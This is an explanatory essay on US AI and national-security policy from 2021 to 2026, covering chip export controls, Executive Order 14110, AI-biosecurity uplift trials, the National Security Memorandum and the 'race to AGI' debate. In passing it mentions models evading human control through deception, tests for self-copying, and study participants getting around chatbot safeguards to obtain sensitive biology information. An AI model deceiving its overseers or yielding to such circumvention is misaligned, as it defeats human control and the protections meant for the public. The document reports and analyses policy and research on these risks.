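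These researchers first wanted China to keep buying foreign chips. Khan and Flynn argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that democracies could then deny chips to particular users and uses, such as weapons programs and surveillance. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* added that control over production would let democracies ensure that the technologies built on chips were developed "safely and ethically". The catastrophic-risk camp wanted something close to this, but such control works only while China keeps buying.

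### Writing the rules

Matheny held three White House posts at once, according to The Wire China: deputy assistant to the president for national security, technology coordinator at the NSC and deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan joined him there, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission, also joined the administration. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, dates the first work on equipment controls to the transition before Biden took office.

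In 2021 the group decided that controlling chipmaking machines was not enough, because Chinese developers could still buy the best chips from American companies. According to WIRED, some officials concluded that the United States should stop selling China those chips rather than keep it dependent on them. Ending sales would give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which the earlier plan had discouraged by letting it keep buying foreign ones.

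Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy, since he brought the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments together. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the group relied on existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Sullivan backed the group while most of Washington was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Biden told his staff to use "a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more broadly.

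Alan Estevez, who had spent three decades at the Pentagon, became the Commerce Department's head of export controls in the spring of 2022. Chhabra and Matheny told him they were planning something big. Estevez recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce, which also has to promote American business, preferred a more tailored list. "Tarun [Chhabra] and I argued all the time", he told WIRED, but they did not argue over whether to constrain China.

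Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and two events that year made officials hurry. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip. In August, China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by firing missiles into surrounding waters and sending almost two hundred aircraft into the island's air defence zone. Later that month the administration privately told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H100 or its predecessor, the A100.

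Sullivan explained the aim in a speech on September 16. He said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as chips was no longer enough and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Only eighteen months earlier, the commission had asked for a two-generation lead. Chhabra later defended the change in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that the Western allies had never aimed to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind during the Cold War, and that the idea became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major enemy planning to fight it.

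The Commerce Department published the rules on October 7, 2022. They required licences for high-performance AI chips and for the equipment to make advanced chips, and the department was presumed to refuse them. The equipment list covered 11 types of machine that had no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal Are Hiding in Plain Sight*. For chips, the department used the foreign direct product rule, which the Trump administration had used against Huawei. The rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so the limits on Nvidia's sales to China also applied to factories in Taiwan.

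Washington imposed the controls before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join, because Chinese companies were buying chipmaking machines as fast as they could and because it wanted to show that it would accept costs itself before asking allies to do the same. The two allies agreed to parallel controls in January 2023. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, described the Japanese government's reasoning to The Wire China: "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States".

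### Different fears, one measure

Officially, the controls were meant to slow China's military modernisation and limit human rights abuses that depend on surveillance technology. Former officials who spoke to WIRED gave a wider range of motives. Some were thinking of AGI, or of a system that could help build its own successors and so leave other countries permanently behind. Others worried about propaganda, automated hacking or biological weapons designed with AI. Others pointed to reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. The controls serve some of these purposes better than others.

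| Fear | Why chips matter | How much the controls help |
|---|---|---|
| China reaches AGI or self-improving AI first | Training such systems would take very large numbers of chips | A lot, if AGI comes before China can make enough chips itself |
| Chinese hacking and propaganda using AI | The state needs strong models and chips to run them on | Somewhat, since smaller or older systems are also useful |
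| Biological weapons designed with AI | Capable models could help with the design | Somewhat against the Chinese state, hardly at all against a terrorist using an American model |
| Missile and nuclear weapons design | Supercomputers simulate flight and explosions | Little, since the work needs few chips |

Chhabra conceded the last point, telling ChinaTalk that weapons modelling was the easiest reason for people to understand in 2022, although export controls would not really affect computing on such a small scale. He said a major reason for the controls was the expected progress of language models, but it was hard to get people to think a year or two ahead.

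Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025, went further and called the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks China's army will get the computing power it wants and that the controls are about economic competition. Chhabra's concession partly supports Ball's criticism. But on military grounds, supporters argued mainly that Beijing can direct its technology companies to help the armed forces, so any strong commercial model is also available to the military, and the United States cannot block military use without blocking commercial use too.

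Officials could disagree about all this and still support the same controls. Each danger seemed to depend on computing power, so nobody had to decide which was the most serious. Buchanan says the controls made sense without any belief in AGI. Estevez thought military planners would prefer an adversary with worse technology whether or not AI was about to transform the world. The immediate costs fell on Nvidia, the toolmakers and China. The controls did not require American AI companies to test anything or slow down, so the two camps had no reason to fight over the policy.

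That made the agreement easy to reach but shallow. One camp could value the lead as room for caution and the other as a chance to go faster, and the October rules did not favour either view. The rules did not address accidents in American laboratories, and they damaged relations with China, whose government Danzig had wanted to involve in safety arrangements. China responded with its own restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths.

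### Closing gaps in 2023 and 2024

Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed just within the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned both and extended the rules to foreign facilities of companies based in China. The department, led by Gina Raimondo, had suggested letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the White House and the three other agencies involved refused. Raimondo did support the wider geographic reach. Buchanan has since said that the 2022 rules should have used the measure adopted in 2023, computing power per unit of chip area.

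The largest tightening came on December 2, 2024, when the Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List and began to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. Two months earlier, reports had emerged that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might have unknowingly produced chips for Huawei.

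Buchanan regrets that the administration did not restrict the memory sooner. He says a more aggressive option on equipment would have been to use the foreign direct product rule for a near-total ban from the start, without negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. It is hard to know whether that would have worked. ASML would have faced American law without its own government's support, and the later agreement on servicing and spare parts might never have happened.

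### Does a lead buy time?

Buchanan's own defence of the policy is modest. He told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that, at best, a lead in computing power "buys us time", and "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". By using the time, he mostly means getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to put American models to work. He compares AI to the tank, which Britain and France developed during the First World War but Germany used better at the start of the Second. In Aschenbrenner's later version of the argument, the US would use part of its lead to make AI safe. These uses can conflict, because an agency in a hurry to adopt a model has less reason to wait until it has been tested.

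Raimondo was more sceptical. In December 2024, the same month her department listed the 140 companies, she told The Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and called export controls "speed bumps". The second phrase implies that the controls cause some delay, so she and Buchanan disagreed more about how much that delay was worth than about what the controls could do.

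A more serious objection is that the controls shorten the lead they are meant to protect. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argued that the controls encourage China to develop its own chipmaking tools and buy more from third countries, so American toolmakers lose sales and eventually their technological leadership. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) raised the possibility that controls on tools would slow progress in chips worldwide.

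Chhabra agrees that China will learn to make advanced chips but denies that the controls are the reason. He argues that Beijing had already decided not to depend on American technology after the first Trump administration acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. He also points to other industries in which China bought foreign goods until it could make them, then pushed out the foreign suppliers. On this view, selling China more chips would have helped its AI developers while they waited for domestic ones, but would not have kept the country dependent.

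The main dispute is about timing. If AI becomes decisive within a few years, as Chhabra expects, a temporary shortage of chips could matter enormously, even if it leads to a stronger Chinese industry later. If that takes fifteen years, China may have its own supply by then, and American companies will have lost the market for nothing. Chhabra now works for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, so his forecast deserves some caution. But disagreement over the same forecast divides Webster's sprinters from the marathoners.

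### The record since 2022

The controls on the most advanced machines have worked. As of June 2026, China had not obtained EUV machines, and Huawei was making only a fraction as many AI chips as the American-led supply chain, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Axios reported in *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) that the best Chinese chips were about five years behind in late 2024. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than it needed.

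The rules on older equipment have worked much less well. Chinese chipmakers led by SMIC bought immersion machines and adapted them for more advanced chips. Khan predicted that China would fall back to 90 nanometres, but he assumed it could not get those machines, so the record does not really test his forecast. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) that toolmakers had continued to supply China with vast quantities of highly capable equipment. Strict rules on a named company reduced its access somewhat, but other companies got around such rules by hiding the real buyer. Ball (2025) told Congress that the American rules for domestic toolmakers were sound and blamed the failure to bring allies into line. The American Enterprise Institute instead faults the 2022 rules for leaving the gap. Both explanations fit the December 2024 exemptions, in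 which Washington chose to respect its allies' slower pace.

Critics say the controls helped to create the industry they were meant to prevent. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a hostile 2026 commentary, notes that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The growth is real, but the figures don't show that the controls caused it. Demand for AI chips rose everywhere, and Huawei had been trying to replace American suppliers since the 2019 ban. Without the controls, though, Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia's best products.

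The controls' effect on AI models is harder to judge. By 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by months, a much smaller gap than the one in chips, partly because China could still buy a lot of hardware. Nvidia legally sold the A800 and H800 there until late 2023 and the weaker H20 after that, and smugglers brought in more chips. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total sales fell from 21 to 13 percent. Chinese researchers also made good use of the chips they had. Chhabra argues that the race would have been much closer without the controls, which seems likely but is impossible to measure.

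On this evidence the controls gained the United States several years in chipmaking and probably some months in AI itself. That is well short of "as large of a lead as possible", and whether it was enough depends on how the country used the time. In late 2025 Buchanan worried that the government was moving in the wrong direction. His example was the firing of Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, whom he called one of the best civil servants he had ever worked with.

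## 2023 to 2024: biological misuse, model testing and the National Security Memorandum

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the release of the chip rules, which dealt with what China might build. Officials now also had to consider what anyone with an internet connection might do with an American product. Biosecurity specialists had been thinking about a version of that question for years.

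Terrorists who want biological weapons have usually lacked the knowledge to make them. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that Danzig had studied, whose members did not understand the bacterium they were trying to use. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions might supply that knowledge. In June 2023 the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and obtained the names of possible pandemic pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show that the chatbots had added anything. A month later Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps and let many more people attempt a large-scale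 biological attack.

People who took this seriously were already in or near the government. Buchanan had become the White House special adviser for AI. Matheny had left the White House in 2022 to run RAND, a research organisation that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, and Alstott, who had worked for him at IARPA, was also at RAND. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test their models for biological and cyber dangers before release. The promise was voluntary, and Biden's staff were working on firmer measures.

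### The October 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Much of it was unrelated to catastrophic risk. Buchanan later said in a public interview, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), that the order covered everything from healthcare to hiring and housing, with some national security "but not a ton". The security provisions are mostly in Section 4 of the order, which the Federal Register (2023) published on November 1.

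They centre on the "dual-use foundation model", which the order defines as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is a form of loss of control that Danzig had thought much less likely than simple error.

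Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of such models report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests to the Commerce Department. Until the government issued guidance on testing, these results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and whether a model might copy itself.

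The duty applied at first to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest model then available, at about a fifth of that. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are specialised and much smaller, so a dangerous one might never reach the general threshold. Owners of the largest computing clusters, those with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and 10^23 in under 17 minutes.

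Counting operations is a crude way to measure danger, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. But a developer knows the count in advance, while a model's abilities are unknown until someone tests it. The chip controls were also meant to limit the amount of computing, so officials who had worked on them already thought in those terms.

Section 4 also addressed the concerns of the China-competition camp. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented computing power to train a large model that could help hackers. A Chinese developer who could not buy the best chips might otherwise have rented them. The requirement that companies describe how they guarded their model weights suited both camps, since both worried about weight theft.

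For biology, the order relied heavily on the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and do much biological research. The department had 270 days to develop tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on how AI might be misused for such weapons, and the Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

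The measure closest to an actual weapon concerned companies that make DNA to order. Biden asked the White House science office for a framework under which these companies would screen both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them. The office published it in April 2024. Biden could not easily force companies to join, so agencies that fund the life sciences were to require their grantees to buy only from companies that followed the framework. This kind of screening works whether an attacker got the plan from an American chatbot, a Chinese open-weight model or a library. But a buyer without federal money could still go to a company that did not screen.

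Sacks later said that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer. That is hard to reconcile with Section 4, which required the largest developers to file reports but did not make them get approval or delay a release. A more reasonable worry was that reporting might lead to licensing. Buchanan insisted that the administration had imposed "no AI regulation".

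### Who wrote Section 4

Just over two weeks before Biden signed the order, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows' network would get Congress to focus on long-term risks instead of rules that would restrain technology companies now. Fortune (2023) summarised the story and described the foundation's influence as covert.

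In December Politico reported on RAND, which had also received significant funding from Open Philanthropy. RAND had played a critical role in drafting the order, according to *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), DailyAI's summary of the report. In a letter to RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, and added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in 2023. The committee linked this to RAND's ties with large technology companies, which it said stood to benefit from the order.

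RAND replied that it had offered initial recommendations on some provisions, and that sharing its research with policymakers was part of its job. A spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Buchanan, who had come to the White House from a university, later faced similar questions. In the Washington Examiner article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress had passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had used it too.

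Neither side seems to deny that RAND helped, but they disagree about how much and whether there was anything wrong with it. The overlap with the testimony proves little, since companies and academics were making similar proposals in 2023. Written drafts are better evidence, but outside experts often draft text for officials, who can change or reject it. The conflict of interest is more serious. Moskovitz, the foundation's main backer, owned a stake in Anthropic until 2025. The Washington Examiner reported that the stake had grown to roughly $500 million by the time he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He might have gained from rules that Anthropic could afford to follow and smaller rivals could not, although the thresholds in the order were high enough to exempt small companies.

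The foundation's money is also hard to assign to one camp. Critics cited by Politico thought it was steering Washington's attention toward distant disasters, while Transformer counts the foundation among those who promoted the idea of a race with China. Both accounts can be true, because many of the same people believed in both dangers.

### What the experiments found

A month after Politico's story about the order, RAND published a study that found no sign that chatbots helped people plan biological attacks. The result counted against the view that RAND's researchers were exaggerating the danger.

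Mouton and colleagues recruited twelve teams of three researchers and gave each team one of four invented identities, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each identity, one team could use only the internet and two could also use a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for an attack. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. A plan with a 9 and a 1 gets 3 instead of 5.

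Teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average and teams without one scored 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and all twelve teams' plans had serious flaws. Results from three extra teams, all with chatbots, suggested that the people mattered more than the software. Two of these teams knew little about biology or chatbots and came last and third from last. The other team was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and came first, but its members had learned more from published research than from the model, and fewer experts had reviewed its plan.

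The study covered planning, not laboratory work. Its chatbots dated from the summer of 2023, and one refused many detailed questions. It also had so few teams that it could have missed a real effect, since its figures are compatible with a gain of up to about 0.8 of a point. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had gone too far in announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack.

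OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published on January 31, tested more people for a shorter time. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. In sessions of up to five hours, participants answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could have detected only very large effects, and that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

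Neither study showed that the chatbots of 2023 were dangerous, but both were too small to show that they were safe. The models they tested are long obsolete, and the participants did no laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to take that last step. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on standard procedures that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a kind of virus that does not cause disease. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five without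 it (6.6 percent).

The results showed some signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the group with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or increased it by a fairly large amount, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely. The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest design task, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

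Results for tasks done on a computer look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another experiment published in 2026, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of four tests. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The main obstacle therefore seems to have shifted from finding information to applying it in hands-on work, although a model that can guide someone through practical mistakes would make that easier too.

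The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. The laboratory trial, about two years into that period, did not support his forecast. Even so, Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that its models would help someone make a biological weapon. These safeguards do not contradict the trial, since a company can take precautions before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

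Biden's order came before all of this evidence. That is a fair criticism of people who said in 2023 that chatbots already made attacks easier, but a weaker one of Section 4, which mostly commissioned tests and studies to find out whether they did.

### Testing without powers

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology to carry out the order's instructions on testing. The administration announced it on November 1, 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback. Christiano had also spent years working on how to keep advanced AI under human control, and few people with that background had held a senior government post.

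The institute could not compel companies to cooperate, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before release, and by December it had tested a newly released OpenAI system. Buchanan said the companies wanted the help because their staff did not know much about biology and the Energy and Defense departments did. Gregory Allen, who was interviewing him, compared the arrangement to government crash tests for cars, which are voluntary but which customers expect. The comparison is imperfect because car buyers care about crash tests for their own safety, whereas most victims of a biological attack would not be the chatbot's customers.

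The Energy Department led on nuclear risks because much of what a tester needs to know about nuclear weapons is secret by law. In July 2024 its Los Alamos laboratory also began to study how well GPT-4o could help people with ordinary laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). The project was meant partly to advance research and partly to understand the danger, so it suited people who wanted to use AI as well as people who feared it.

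### The National Security Memorandum

Section 4 had also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three goals for the United States: leading the world in developing safe AI, using AI in its security agencies, and shaping international rules. In the published text, Biden warned of "losing ground to strategic competitors" but did not name China. A classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI.

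Each camp could find much of what it wanted in the document, and some provisions served both.

| Provision | Deadline | Whose concern it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Look for ways to speed up visas for people working on sensitive technologies | 90 days | China-competition camp |
| Review intelligence priorities to find foreign threats to American AI and chip companies | 90 days | Both, since stolen weights would help China and anyone else who got them |
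| Build the ability to run classified tests of models' hacking skills (NSA) | 120 days | Catastrophic-risk camp |
| Develop tests of whether models add to nuclear and radiological risks (Energy Department) | 120 days | Catastrophic-risk camp |
| Write a strategy on international AI rules, including how to engage with competitors | 120 days | Both, for different reasons |
| Try to test at least two frontier models before release (AI Safety Institute) | 180 days | Catastrophic-risk camp |
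| Plan classified tests of models' help with chemical and biological weapons | 210 days | Catastrophic-risk camp |

The tests assigned to the AI Safety Institute reflected the catastrophic-risk camp's growing influence. Besides testing models for hacking and weapons risks, the institute was to check whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development of other dangerous models. Biden also told agencies to define prohibited uses of AI. The framework released with the memorandum barred them from using AI to remove a human from the process by which the president decides to use nuclear weapons.

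The memorandum opens with the China-competition camp's argument. Biden argued that the United States would lose its lead in AI without government help, and promised new computing facilities, easier permits for data centers and their power supply, and faster military purchases of AI. Most of the sections on the government's own use of AI are about removing obstacles. They also require safeguards for privacy and civil rights, which mattered to many in Biden's party but are not a main concern of either camp.

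Sullivan explained how the two halves fitted together in a speech at the National Defense University that day. He said that "our lead is not guaranteed" and that America could have the best team and still lose by not putting it on the field. He also called for testing the most advanced systems before their release, and argued that this would make the country faster because people hesitate to use tools they lack confidence in. Early safety standards, he said, had let trains run faster. Buchanan used the same railroad comparison in December, when Allen told him that a panelist thought the order and the memorandum read like the work of two different administrations. Buchanan replied that they were "written by the same people" and that "you can go faster when you go safer".

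This NSCAI argument for testing is convincing for the government's own use of AI, but weaker for tests of whether a model could help a terrorist. Those tests don't make the model more useful to the armed forces, and if the result is bad, the developer has to spend time fixing the model or not release it. The railroads' safety standards also followed years of accidents that each harmed a limited number of people, and learning about pandemics that way would cause unacceptable harm.

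The memorandum told the institute to pass its findings and any recommendations to the developer if it found that a model could seriously harm the public. It did not give any official the power to stop a release, or explain how to weigh a dangerous result against the US lead over China. Only two companies were cooperating and the US was comfortably ahead, so the issue may not have seemed urgent. Avoiding it probably also helped officials from both camps agree on the text.

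Readers who cared most about China generally liked the memorandum. *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (Castro 2024) took it as a sign that the administration understood the danger of losing the race. The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* presented it as an effort to maintain an advantage over China and other nations. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of Biden, was harsher, arguing that for his team "safety always came first" and that policy to secure the lead took a long time. But the administration's first big decision about AI was to impose the 2022 chip controls, a year before it required any developer to report a safety test.

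The memorandum's main weakness was its timing. Apart from a few tasks due within 30 or 45 days, every deadline fell after Biden left office, and even the 90-day ones came two days after Trump's inauguration. Buchanan expected "far more continuity than not", since he did not think the ideas were partisan. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day, and a second order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything done under the 2023 order, including the memorandum, which that order had called for.

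### Talking to Beijing

The administration had begun to engage China on AI before the memorandum asked for a strategy for doing so. Biden and Xi agreed to a dialogue about AI risks near San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. For *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, Chivvis and Hsia (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials about the administration's wider China policy. They found that the White House did not regard dialogue as a concession and used it to reduce misperception and manage risk while competing. Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge that these are the officials' own accounts of their motives, but the administration's conduct fits them.

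Chhabra, a key architect of the chip controls, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. The choice reassured people who feared that China would use safety talks to bargain for chips. Officials told reporters beforehand that American technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. In Geneva the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about the restrictions. Sullivan called the meeting "candid and constructive" in his October speech and said the United States should always be willing to discuss the technology with China. He added that talking did not lessen American concerns about Beijing's use of AI for repression and disinformation.

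By May 2024, Britain, France and the United States had made the commitment that the NSCAI recommended, to leave any decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. That month, a State Department official publicly urged Russia and China to do the same. On November 16, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreement is the closest the two governments came in these years to the diplomacy Danzig had recommended. It was easy to accept because neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, and competition-minded officials could support it without giving anything up. It has no means of verification, and it does not address Danzig's objection to the "human in the loop", since a leader could keep full control of the decision and still act on a false warning from an AI system. Working out how to prevent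 that would have taken many more meetings, but the two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

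## 2024 to early 2025: the argument for reaching AGI before China, and the replies

In June 2024, while Biden's staff were writing the National Security Memorandum, Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more drastic case in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI smarter than people, argued that the free world's survival depended on building superintelligence before China did. That November, the idea gained official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members voted for the report.

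The case for racing has four steps:

1. AGI is near.
2. The first country to reach it will gain a lasting advantage over the others.
3. China is racing to get there first.
4. The United States must therefore go as fast as it can.

Some supporters of racing don't accept every step of this argument as stated. Aschenbrenner thought China would start racing later, and wanted a lead partly so that the United States could slow down without falling behind. The commissioners came closer to accepting the argument as stated.

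Some advocates had money at stake, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing the essay, and Transformer reports that it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon.

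### Is AGI near?

Aschenbrenner expected AGI as soon as 2027, according to Lawfare. He expected a bigger change soon afterwards, when AI systems that could do AI research would design better successors. Those would do the same work faster, until their owner had the equivalent of billions of scientists smarter than any human. AI researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

The commissioners defined AGI less carefully. They called it "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched an ordinary person at everything could automate a lot of office work, but the military case for racing depends on a system that surpasses the best human minds and might redesign weapons.

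Many people doubted that AGI was imminent. Krishnan, the Trump adviser who wanted to measure success by market share, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That judgment was premature. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic thought its Mythos model was edging closer to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI.

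R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, raised a different doubt in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). He said that nobody will get a memo announcing AGI and that one can argue some form of it already exists. If it is unclear when AGI has been reached, it is hard to say what a country gains by reaching it first.

### Would the first country gain a lasting advantage?

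Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if superintelligent researchers compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, each year of lead would be worth at least ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would be as decisive as the coalition's.

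He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and new defences could shoot down the rest. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

Paul Scharre, by contrast, compared AI with electricity in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Such technologies bring power mainly to countries that use them throughout their economies. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent. That advantage took a century to develop and went to the countries that built factories, regardless of which country had the first steam engine. Edelman likewise argued in 2026 that power comes from spreading AI through an economy. However, Scharre was writing about the AI of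 2021, and the comparison is weaker for machines that could do the research and design the factories.

Theft is a more serious problem for Aschenbrenner's case. He thought security at American labs was so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms, or even a finished system, and then run its own intelligence explosion with fewer precautions. If so, China wouldn't need to reach AGI first. He proposed locking down the labs within 12 to 24 months, but the original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since Soviet spies worked inside it. A lasting lead is possible, but only if research speeds up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, the labs prevent theft, and industry turns new designs into weapons before rivals catch up.

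### Was China racing for it?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models were comparable to those of second-tier American labs. He expected Beijing to make an extraordinary effort once it "wakes up to AGI", and thought it could succeed, partly by stealing whatever algorithms it lacked. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, and he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the price. In ten years China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

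The commissioners mentioned AGI only where they recommended racing for it, and they offered no evidence that China was racing for it too. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, defended it to Axios (2025) by arguing that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought.

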